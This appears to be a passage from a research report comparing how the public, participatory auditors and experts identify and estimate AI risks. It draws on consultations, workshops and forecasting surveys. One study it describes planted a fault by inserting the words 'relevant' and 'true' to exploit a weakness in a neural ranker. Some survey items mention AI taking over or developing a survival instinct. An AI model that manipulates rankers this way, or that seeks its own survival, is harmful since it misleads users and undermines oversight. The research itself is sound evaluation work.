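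The Collective Intelligence Project made six recommendations, including tests for overreliance, monitoring of AI systems after release, and evidence that companies enforce their own rules on acceptable use. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. It also pointed to work already under way, such as grants to ten teams developing democratic ways to influence AI. Its printed response did not promise a particular test or give a date.

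OpenAI kept its promise to listen and reply. But it had not promised to act on each recommendation or explain why it hadn't, so the agreement would not satisfy critics of token participation.

The consultation was one of several such projects. By October 2023 the organisation's partners also included Anthropic, Taiwan's digital ministry and the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Its work with Anthropic used public input to align a language model.

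### Opinions before and after discussion

Someone who compares two short statements may decide within seconds. In a deliberative poll, organisers question a random sample of people, give them briefing material and time to discuss it with each other and with specialists, and then ask the same questions again. This shows which opinions people keep after learning more. For instance, the man at the roundtable might have voted differently if he had known earlier that chatbots do not learn from him.

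Suppose a hospital asks 200 patients whether its triage software should raise ten extra false alarms to catch one more critical case. These invented results show why the overall percentages aren't enough.

| | Agree afterwards | Disagree afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed before** | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| **Disagreed before** | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| **Total** | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Agreement rises 15 percentage points, from 40% to 55%, but 70 of the 200 patients (35%) changed their minds, some in each direction. Part of the rise may also have a cause other than the discussions, such as a newspaper report of a missed heart attack between the two polls. If agreement rises from 40% to 46% in a second random sample that answers both polls without discussing anything, then only about nine of the 15 points are due to the discussions.

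The organisers of a deliberative poll write the briefing material, so they influence the result more than the organisers of a quick vote do. A briefing that describes a missed stroke in detail and mentions crowding in one line will probably make participants more willing to accept false alarms. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies reduce this danger by letting people with opposing interests check the material beforehand. Neither format is good for discovering unknown harms, because participants spend most of their time on a question that somebody else has defined.

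### Lay proposals for dealing with harm

A consultation can also ask people for remedies. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked laypeople who should do what about harms from generative AI in the media. Each respondent read three short stories set in the United States five years in the future. Each story illustrated one type of harm, such as misinformation, addiction or unemployment. For each story, respondents suggested four actors and what each should do. Each of the ten types of harm received about 48 proposals, which at twelve per person implies about 40 respondents. A second group rated how much they agreed with the proposals and how urgent they considered them. A language model then turned the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers.

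The researchers had chosen all ten harms, so respondents could not add a new type. The researchers started from earlier ratings of each harm on a scale from 1 to 5 and calculated a weighted average, with 40% of the weight on severity and 20% each on plausibility, magnitude and the effect on vulnerable groups. Under this formula, a severe but implausible harm can get the same score as a moderate but highly plausible one. For example, a harm with a severity of 5 and a plausibility of 1 ties with one with a severity of 3 and a plausibility of 5 if their other ratings are equal.

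An expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten harms (changing job roles, clickbait and opinion monopolies) with others that policy seemed more likely to influence. Overreliance on AI was one of the three added, so its inclusion is not evidence of how worried the public was.

The team also merged similar proposals and removed those that no policy could carry out, such as asking families to intervene when a relative becomes addicted to AI content. This reduced about 480 proposals to 228. As in the consultation with OpenAI, ideas were kept only if they were useful to the intended reader. However, Barnett and colleagues examined the rejected proposals separately.

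OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the stories. The researchers preferred these to stories by people, which tend to combine several harms, making them harder to use in a survey about one harm at a time. That choice makes sense for ranking remedies, but the combinations may be the most useful part for finding risks. A person might describe how losing a job leads someone to spend all day with a chatbot and then to believe false news, and a list of separate harms would miss that chain.

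### Patients, parents and teachers as auditors

Participatory audits leave more room for people to raise harms that no one listed in advance. In the UK, the Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) project held workshops with 17 people who had no expertise in AI. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), they included patient representatives, teachers and parents, all of whom might use the two systems in question or be affected by them.

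The first system, SPARRA, predicts which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment within the next year, and the National Health Service already uses it. The second, a prototype called the School Attachment Monitor, analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. Participants had to identify the effects each system might have, decide how to measure them, and suggest tools that would make such an audit easier.

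Participants easily found possible problems, including some that the developers did not seem to have considered. Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, report that some of the effects were missing from current taxonomies of AI risks and harms. This is direct evidence that affected people can add to a list of risks, although its strength depends on how detailed the taxonomies are. Suppose a parent says that children will stop talking freely if they know a computer is judging how they feel about their mother. One assessor might call this a new harm and another might file it under "loss of privacy". Even if it belongs under an existing heading, the parent's description is more useful to a developer than the heading.

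The researchers had initially concentrated on harms, but participants also wanted to record benefits. They disliked marking each aspect of a system as a pass or a fail and asked for a third option for effects that were neither. Both requests matter for risk evaluation, because deciding whether a risk is tolerable requires knowing what people gain by accepting it.

Participants had the most trouble deciding how to measure the systems' effects. They found this daunting, although step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics helped. This fits the division between identifying risks and estimating them, because a patient can explain why a wrong prediction would frighten people without knowing how many wrong predictions to expect.

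PHAWM has since tried to make the process easier to repeat. *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* (O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson) describes a clickable diagram that guides auditors through different steps depending on whether a system makes predictions or generates content, and on how much access they have to its inner workings. The framework uses the word "event" instead of "harm" so that auditors can record both good and bad effects and judge the likelihood and size of each. O'Hara and colleagues call it an early version that still needs testing in different fields. The project released a free audit tool in February 2026, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026).

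### A planted error in search results

The PHAWM workshops could not show what the participants overlooked, because nobody had a complete list of the systems' effects. In a separate study, *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) hid a known fault in a search engine to see whether users would notice it. They recruited 21 people on a university campus for three workshops of two and a half hours. They built the search engine to rank Wikipedia articles with either BM25, a model that matches keywords, or MonoT5, a neural network that takes meaning into account.

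Participants first searched for "famous doctor" with each model. BM25 returned mostly useless pages that contained the right words, and MonoT5 returned biographies. On a standard measure that rewards relevant results near the top, BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored a perfect 1. But the participants noticed that most of the doctors in MonoT5's results were dead European men, which the score did not reflect.

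At the start of each workshop, the researchers showed participants a Wikipedia search for "chemist" in which the biographies lacked diversity of gender and ethnicity, and encouraged them to think about bias in search results. This may have led participants to look for the same problem among doctors. The finding still shows that the standard measure misses something users care about, but it is weaker evidence that users would have raised it unprompted.

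The last task, a search for the painkiller Tylenol, contained the hidden fault. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography of Helen Keaney. The first two words exploit a known weakness in MonoT5, and the third links the biography to the search. The changes lifted the biography from 17th place into the top five, the only results the participants saw.

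At first the participants accepted the ranking, and one thought the results were a good mix. They became suspicious of the biography only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely, and even then some misidentified the cause. One suspected that the AI had made something up, and another thought it was a publicity stunt.

Rezk and colleagues blame trust that participants had built up in the earlier tasks, when MonoT5 did much better than BM25. The explanation is plausible, and several participants said afterwards that they had expected more of AI. But everybody did the tasks in the same order and nobody saw the manipulated page in results from BM25, so the study can't separate trust in the model from tiredness, politeness towards the organisers, or a general habit of skimming search results. The study could have tested the explanation by having half of the participants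 search for Tylenol first. If that half had spotted the biography more often, trust would be the better explanation.

The workshops produced a list of harms in four groups, which concern what people know (such as misplaced trust), who appears in the results, how the search system works, and society at large. It covers in more detail than existing general lists the problems particular to search engines, such as not knowing where the articles come from and having no way to report a bad result. It also includes vulnerability to manipulation, but that item came only partly from the participants, who became concerned about it mostly after the researchers had revealed the trick.

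### Community auditors compared with researchers

In a larger study, *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested whether laypeople can tell serious risks from minor ones. They asked 110 people recruited online to assess descriptions of 13 government AI systems, such as ones for allocating public housing or detecting immigration fraud. Each participant assessed up to three systems, rating how risky a mistake by the system would be, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and picking the groups it might harm from a list that included age, disability and gender.

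The researchers had also given each system a severity code from 1 to 5. Participants' average rating rose by 0.14 points for each one-point increase in the code. The relationship was statistically significant, so the participants were not answering at random, but it was weak. The expected difference in ratings between systems coded 1 and 5 was only 0.56 points.

The participants did distinguish between systems, giving immigration fraud detection an average rating of 4.33 and renewable energy optimisation 3.20. So the weak relationship may mean that they had their own idea of what makes a mistake serious. They rated the risk of a mistake, whereas the codes also reflected how unequally the harm would fall.

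Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues describe the codes as "expert", but the experts were the researchers, so the study measures how far the participants agreed with them. Independent specialists in housing or immigration might have agreed more with the participants, or with neither group.

The same problem affects the test of whether participants knew who might be harmed. In 81.5% of cases, they named at least one group on the researchers' list. On average, they named 52% of the expected groups for each system, with large differences between groups.

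| Group | Share of cases in which participants named it, when the researchers expected it |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity, national origin | At least 86% |
| Gender | 50% |
| Age | 43% |
| Parental status | 29% |

An organiser who knows about these omissions could prompt people to think about parents or older applicants. Participants also named groups that the researchers had not listed for any system, such as veterans and people of a particular sexual orientation, and the study counts these as false positives. Some probably were, since a person can tick every box to be safe. But a participatory audit is supposed to find harms that experts have overlooked, and scoring answers against the researchers' list treats every such discovery as a mistake.

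The training may also have influenced the answers. Participants first watched a video about AI bias and answered two questions about it, and the researchers excluded anyone who got either wrong. The remaining participants then followed an example by Eric, a fictional social worker who cares about housing and employment. The researchers acknowledge that Eric's example may have steered participants towards social equality. They reply that people need some guidance to do an audit, and that real auditors would probably receive brief training as well.

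Age, gender, income, education and minority status had no significant effect on the risk ratings. The researchers suggest that organisers should put more effort into good discussion than into demographic representation. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, since only 14 of the 130 survey respondents had a disability and five were immigrants or refugees, so the study could easily have missed real differences. The participants also had no personal stake in most of the systems. Someone whose housing application depends on an algorithm might judge it differently from someone of the same age and income who reads about it online.

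### How many people an audit needs

The audits had between 17 and 110 participants, and critics can fairly say that such groups do not represent the public. Seventeen of the 21 people in the search workshops were under 35, many were students, and all had expressed an interest in the subject. Rezk and colleagues reply that qualitative research values depth of discussion more than statistical generalisation.

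A small group is often enough to find a harm, because only one person has to notice it. If a share p of the population would notice a particular harm, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of people who would notice the harm | 17 people | 21 people | 110 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 58% | 66% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 19% | 67% |

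A workshop of about twenty people will almost certainly find a harm that one person in five would notice, but will probably miss one that only one in a hundred would. These estimates assume that participants are chosen at random and notice harms independently. If the few people who would notice a harm speak a language that the organisers do not use in their advertisements, the chance of finding it is zero, however large the group. Deliberate recruitment can help more than a larger sample in such cases, because ten interpreters may find problems that a thousand other people would miss.

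In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school teachers in Hawaii, where schools must include Hawaiian language and culture in their lessons. The paper describes a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook that mentioned a friendly welcome, growing tensions and his death, but left out that Cook had tried to kidnap a ruling chief and that his crew had brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians. A general test of factual accuracy might not catch such an answer, because everything in it can be correct and still give pupils a misleading picture.

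The teachers also wanted a tool that would trace where an answer came from. Developers already offer features that cite sources, but the teachers cared about the genealogy of knowledge, which is central to Hawaiian culture. Zhao and colleagues warn that the particular harms may not generalise beyond these teachers. Such an audit is therefore harder to use for a product with customers in a hundred countries, although the developer could repeat the method elsewhere.

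The number of people who mention a harm in a workshop is a poor guide to how common the harm is, because once one participant describes a problem, others recognise it and mention it too.

### Harms that participants cannot see

People can audit a system only if they know it exists and can see what it does. Participants in the search workshops had an interface in front of them, but a patient whom triage software puts in the wrong queue may know only that the wait was long. Developers rarely consult such people. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed practitioners and found that 32% thought their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% involved any of those people. Most consultation consisted of prototype trials or usability tests, which require participants to use the product.

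Rare catastrophes are even harder to audit for, because nobody has experienced them. None of the audits covered events that could kill a million people, and examining a search page or a hospital prediction more closely would not reveal such a risk. Public consultations can include these risks. In the vote for OpenAI, statements about advanced AI, such as systems that take over or develop a survival instinct, ranked sixth of the 15 categories. This shows that people were concerned about the subject, but not how likely they thought these outcomes were.

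Defenders of participation can point out that experts have no experience of AI catastrophes either, and that their estimates vary widely. Lay participants might also notice weaknesses in the institutions that are supposed to prevent a disaster. For instance, a nurse knows whether staff read the emergency manual. Still, judging whether an AI model could help someone make a dangerous virus requires technical knowledge, and some of the details are too dangerous to share in a public workshop. For those risks, the public has a stronger claim to decide how much risk is acceptable than to estimate how large the risk is.

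### The missing comparison with experts

Supporters of participatory audits often say that users find harms that experts miss. The Eticas Foundation, which promotes community-led audits, gives a good reason to expect this: auditors test only the hypotheses they think of, and people who live with a system will think of others. But none of the audits of PHAWM's two systems, the search engine or the government scenarios gave the same task to a separate group of independent experts. The researchers compared participants' findings with published lists, standard measures or their own judgement. An experienced search engineer asked to look for social harms for two and a half hours might also have noticed that the famous doctors were all alike.

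A fair comparison of engineers and users would give both groups the same system, instructions and time, and count the harms each group found. Suppose the engineers find 24 harms, the users find 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The users have then found eight harms that the engineers missed, and the engineers have found 12 that the users missed.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many harms remain undiscovered. The users found 12 of the engineers' 24 harms, or half. If the 20 harms the users found are also half of all harms, the total is 40. The two groups together found 32, so about eight are still unknown. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish they catch a second time. The method works only if the groups search independently and every harm is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups will notice the obvious harms,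 which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

An organiser could plant a few faults, as in the Tylenol search, and count how many each group misses. The lay participants failed to notice the altered biography, but there was no expert group to compare them with, so it is unclear whether professionals would have done better.

### Whether the findings change anything

There is little evidence so far that these exercises have changed products. OpenAI replied to the consultation in general terms. The search workshops used a system the researchers built themselves, and the workshops' stated aim was accountability rather than improvement. The community auditors assessed written scenarios, so there was no developer to act on their answers. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues call for studies that follow audit findings through to actual deployment decisions.

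The participants in the search workshops noticed this problem themselves. When the researchers gave them filters and a button that automatically balanced the results, they found it easier to see bias but felt the fix came too late. One compared it to putting tape over a problem that began much earlier. They wanted a way to challenge a ranking and report harmful results to someone who could correct them.

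*WeAudit* (2025) describes a system meant to connect users of AI image generators with developers. Users document harms, and the system helps turn their findings into reports for the developers. The researchers warn that developers still have much more power than users, and that new policies may be necessary to correct this. They also ask how to reward users fairly for the work. The Eticas Foundation says that audits of this kind can shift the burden of proof onto individuals who lack the technical knowledge to build a case.

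Supporters have two replies. First, PHAWM's researchers think companies could advertise a product as safer because a varied group of people had checked it from the beginning. This would give companies a reason to hold audits, but it may also tempt them to choose lenient auditors. Second, supporters argue that most of these projects were meant to develop a method, so it is too early to expect better products from them. That is fair for a prototype tested with 17 people, but PHAWM's tool is now available to any organisation, and its users could publish what the auditors reported, what the developer changed, and whether the harm then became less common.

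## Surveys that put the same questions to experts and the public

None of the audits gave independent experts the same task as the lay participants. Several surveys have asked experts and the public the same questions, though about AI in general rather than one system. The results seem to conflict. In one survey, the public considers an AI disaster much less likely than experts do, but in another, the public sees considerably more risk than experts do.

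### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly asked a standing panel for forecasts about AI, with written reasons. According to its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it started the project because little work had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI.

The panel began with about 340 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for differences in thinking between people who like answering forecasting surveys and people who would never fill one in.

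The ninth set of questions, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

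Fifty deaths is a low threshold, since a single plane crash can kill more people than that. The panel also considered a disaster in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

| Event | AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
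| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | Not specified | – | 62% | – |

A statement such as "experts put the risk of an AI disaster at 62%" is of little use without a definition of "disaster", because the same panel's figure for the same deadline is 1% or 5% under other definitions.

Wave 9 also addressed how much of the danger would exist without AI, a question the study by Saeri and colleagues left open. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on the 10% scale by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was about two thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Some panellists doubted that anyone could separate AI risk from other risks, because they expected AI to play a part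 in almost every route to catastrophe.

### A German survey in which the public sees more risk

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, surveyed 119 academics who work with AI, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026.

The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "promotes innovation" or "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. Each cell below gives the experts' average first and the public's second.

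| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average of all 71 statements* | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | 15 / −5 | −4 / −20 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 55 / 6 | 39 / −15 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −62 / −27 | −92 / −66 |
| supervises our private life | 61 / 56 | 65 / 67 | −4 / −28 | −67 / −51 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |

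On average, the public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did. In the second row, the experts approved of AI that decides on treatments and the public disapproved, which matters for a hospital that plans to buy triage software.

The groups' priorities were closer than these averages suggest. Across the 71 statements, the experts' and the public's value ratings had a correlation of 0.86, so both groups mostly liked and disliked the same things.

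Individual rows deserve some caution because each of the 119 experts rated only 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated any one statement. The public's answers also cluster near the middle of the scale. Their average benefit rating for the destruction of humanity was −29, although almost anyone who thought about the question would choose the lowest value. Brauner and colleagues suggest that the experts' ratings are more widely spread because their judgement is more nuanced, but the same pattern could appear if some members of the public, who were paid about one euro each, answered carelessly.

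### How people can expect less harm and feel more at risk

The two surveys measured different things. Wave 9 participants estimated the probability that a defined event would happen. Brauner and colleagues asked how risky each development seemed "for you personally". People can base such a rating on how likely the development is, how bad it would be, or how little control they would have over it.

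Neither probability nor severity alone explains these "risk" ratings. Both groups rated AI that supervises private life as riskier than AI that destroys humanity. The experts did so even though they rated the destruction of humanity as the worse outcome (a value of −81, against −67 for surveillance), probably because they considered surveillance far more likely. The public rated surveillance as the worse outcome, perhaps because people can more easily imagine it happening to them.

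Brauner and colleagues' likelihood ratings are closer to what Wave 9 measured, and they conflict less with its results. Experts rated most developments, including misuse by criminals, as more likely than the public did, but the most extreme dangers were an exception. The public thought it fairly likely that humans would lose control of AI (18), while the experts thought it unlikely (−24).

The surveys also differ in country, language and choice of experts, any of which could contribute to the gap. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows a cleaner comparison, because the same groups answered questions about both disasters and AI's overall effect. In Wave 8, a month before the disaster question, participants judged AI's likely effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

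| | Expect a positive impact (Wave 8) | Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 (Wave 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 70% |
| Experts | 57.5% | 62% |
| Public | 42.0% | 35% |

The most optimistic group also gave the highest chance of a disaster. People can consistently hold both views. Most consider aviation a benefit, for example, even though it has had many accidents with more than 50 deaths.

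One likely reason for the pattern is that the public expects AI to matter less than experts do, and a less powerful technology has fewer opportunities to cause a disaster or do good. Wave 8 used a scale of technological importance, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. On average, experts who had also taken part in the first wave expected AI to reach 8.06 by 2040, while the public expected 7.25.

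Experts and the public may also differ in how far they separate risk from benefit. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended strongly to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). Among the experts, the correlation was only −0.30. Many laypeople may thus have a general feeling for or against AI that influences both ratings, whereas more of the experts may see AI as both useful and dangerous.

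The public's ratings also depend on which failures people can see. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans stories about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with developers' choices, such as careless data collection. Eight experts checked which failure each story illustrated but did not take the survey, so the study does not show whether experts would have noticed more.

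### Worry about jobs and forecasts of jobs

In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys from 2024, 56% of US adults were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 25% of experts. The groups were closer on other topics. In each group, 55% were highly concerned about bias, and 66% of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information.

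There is reason to doubt that the public differs from experts because it expects more job losses. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only a small decline in the share of people who work or look for work, in line with an ageing population.

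The groups differed much more over what to do. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining. The public supported those but also wanted broader ones, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Two people who agree that AI will eliminate one job in twenty can still disagree about how much protection workers need, especially if only one of them is at risk of losing a job.

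In a risk assessment, surveys of worry and estimates of risk therefore cannot replace each other. If patients are more worried about triage software than physicians are, a hospital should first find out whether the patients expect more errors, because figures on missed cases can help only if they do.

### Do experts and the public weigh risk differently?

Brauner and colleagues suggest that the public's view may also be more negative because laypeople give risk more weight than experts do. They used regression, which finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from others, to predict each person's average value rating from their average risk and benefit ratings.

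Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Benefit has about three times the weight of risk in the experts' formula and about twice the weight of risk in the public's. An expert and a layperson can therefore give the same ratings for risk and benefit but reach opposite verdicts, as these two invented cases show.

| Risk rating | Benefit rating | Experts' predicted verdict | Public's predicted verdict |
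|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 48 | +2 | −2 |
| 10 | 15 | −3 | +3 |

In the first case, where AI is very risky but useful, the experts narrowly approve and the public narrowly disapproves, because the public's formula subtracts more for risk. In the second case, where both risk and benefit are low, the public is more favourable than the experts, because the experts' formula starts from a lower constant.

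These differences are tiny on a scale from −100 to +100, and they explain almost none of the gap between the groups. For the public's average ratings (a risk of 34.7 and a benefit of −5.2), the public's formula gives a value of −19.8 and the experts' formula gives −20.1. So if the public weighed risk and benefit as experts do, its average verdict would hardly change. The public is more negative because it sees more risk and less benefit.

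Even the finding that the public gives risk more weight depends on the method. In an appendix, Brauner and colleagues repeated the regression using the 71 statements, rather than the people, as the units of analysis.

| | Experts: risk | Public: risk | Experts: benefit | Public: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing people | −0.195 | −0.361 | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| Comparing statements | −0.483 | −0.504 | 0.795 | 0.710 |

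In the comparison of statements, the weights for risk were almost the same in both groups, and experts gave somewhat more weight to benefit. With these weights and their constants, no pair of risk and benefit ratings on the scale would make the experts approve and the public disapprove.

Both regressions can be correct, because the first compares people who generally see AI as risky with people who don't, while the second compares risky uses of AI with safer ones. A hospital that wants to know how patients would react to a riskier version of its software needs something closer to the second. There is little evidence here that patients would react more negatively to the extra risk than physicians would, if both groups saw it as equally large.

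### Who counts as an expert

All of these comparisons depend on whom the organisers call experts. Brauner and colleagues recruited through their own networks and by writing to authors, and required at least basic knowledge and more than a year's experience in AI. Of the 119 people they recruited, 62 rated their own expertise as "basic knowledge" or "well-informed" rather than "expert" or "recognized authority".

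O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used a much broader definition. In the summer of 2024, they invited almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, an online research archive, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

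| Study | Who counted as an expert | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Prominent computer scientists and economists, AI industry staff, policy specialists | About 340 |
| Saeri and colleagues | People with jobs or publications in AI governance and risk | 272 |
| Brauner and colleagues | Academics with some knowledge of AI | 119 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of recent AI papers | 4,260 |

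Only 9% of the arXiv authors thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. But when the researchers selected harms from a list, their top three were the same as the public's: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction.

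O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of the 3,718 answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or irreversibly harm it, accounted for 3.4%. The researchers see this as a corrective to public debate, in which extinction is a prominent topic.

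The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Separate categories covered "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into several categories. That would be more than any single category in the survey, but merging the various forms of misuse in the same way would bring them to nearly 25%. Worries about advanced AI are more common than the 3.4% figure suggests, but they are a minority concern under either count.

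The figure also doesn't show how likely the researchers think extinction is. Somebody who gives it a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues avoided asking for probabilities because they believe such questions hide the diversity of researchers' views and imply that researchers have privileged access to the future. Their open question revealed a wide range of concerns, but an assessor who needs a probability will have to ask for one.

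### Differences between fields and employers

In the first three waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, economists and AI company staff mostly did not disagree as groups, though one would expect them to if the definition of an expert matters so much. The institute compared the fields in pairs on questions about the speed of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagreed widely, but their field did little to predict their answers.

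This seems to contradict the medical evidence, in which a clinician's specialty clearly affected ratings. But those clinicians were judging whether treatments were appropriate, including ones they provided themselves, whereas the panel was forecasting events. The comparisons were also about progress rather than risk.

Experts' answers differ more by employer when the question concerns the AI industry's conduct. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Balancing a panel by employer may therefore matter more when it judges whether a risk is tolerable than when it forecasts technical progress.

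A panel's gender mix can also affect its results. In Pew's survey, 53% of male experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 30% of female experts. At those rates, about 48% of a panel that was 80% male would be more excited than concerned, compared with about 42% of an evenly split panel. Men made up 81% of the arXiv authors surveyed and 78% of Brauner and colleagues' experts.

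### Comparing 16% with 21.5%

It is tempting to check one expert panel against another. Wave 9 experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one occurs, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16%.

Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030. This is odd because their catastrophe is generally much worse than the Wave 9 event. It requires more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or equally serious intangible harm, whereas the Wave 9 event requires only 50 deaths. Anyone who gave both answers would usually be contradicting themselves, since a disaster that kills a million people also meets the 50-death threshold.

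The two panels do seem to differ in how worried they are, but the figures are not strictly comparable, for several reasons.

The 16% combines two medians, while 21.5% is a mean, which a few very worried panellists can raise. Multiplying medians also causes problems of its own. Suppose three experts give these answers:

| | Chance of the event by 2050 | Chance that it comes by 2031, if it happens | Product |
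|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 62% | 60% | 37% |
| Expert B | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Expert C | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| **Median** | 62% | 25% | 22.5% |

The medians in the first two columns multiply to about 16%, but the experts' actual median answer for 2031 is 22.5%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median. The multiplication also assumes that the one-in-four figure is conditional on the event happening, as the even odds for 2035 are, which the institute's wording leaves slightly unclear. If the figure were the overall chance by 2031, the comparison would be between 25% and 21.5%, and the puzzle would be smaller.

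The definitions differ in which harms they count and over what period, as well as in the number of deaths. MIT's summary includes intangible harms such as a collapse of democratic norms or privacy, which might kill nobody and so fall outside the Wave 9 definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the catastrophe as a single event, but some panellists added up losses over five years, which makes a catastrophe far more likely under their reading.

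The assumptions about safeguards may matter most. The panel estimated 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. Wave 9 participants were forecasting what will actually happen, including any preventive action by governments and companies. The 16% lies between the panel's two estimates, although the lower threshold of 50 deaths should have pushed it higher.

Recruitment probably also contributed, since Saeri and colleagues sought out people who work on AI risk, whereas the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes many economists and computer scientists who do not specialise in it. To measure this effect, one team would have to ask the other's panel exactly the same question it asked its own.

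### A share of votes reported as a probability

Wording can also mislead the people who run a survey. For its first report, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops cancer cures. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

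The experts had answered a different question, about what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. A critic pointed out in November 2025 that this is a forecast of vote shares, which are not probabilities. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer. Suppose one expert is certain that the panel will be divided in 2030 and that 23% will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that rapid progress will win the vote. The second might instead answer 0%, the result they consider most likely.

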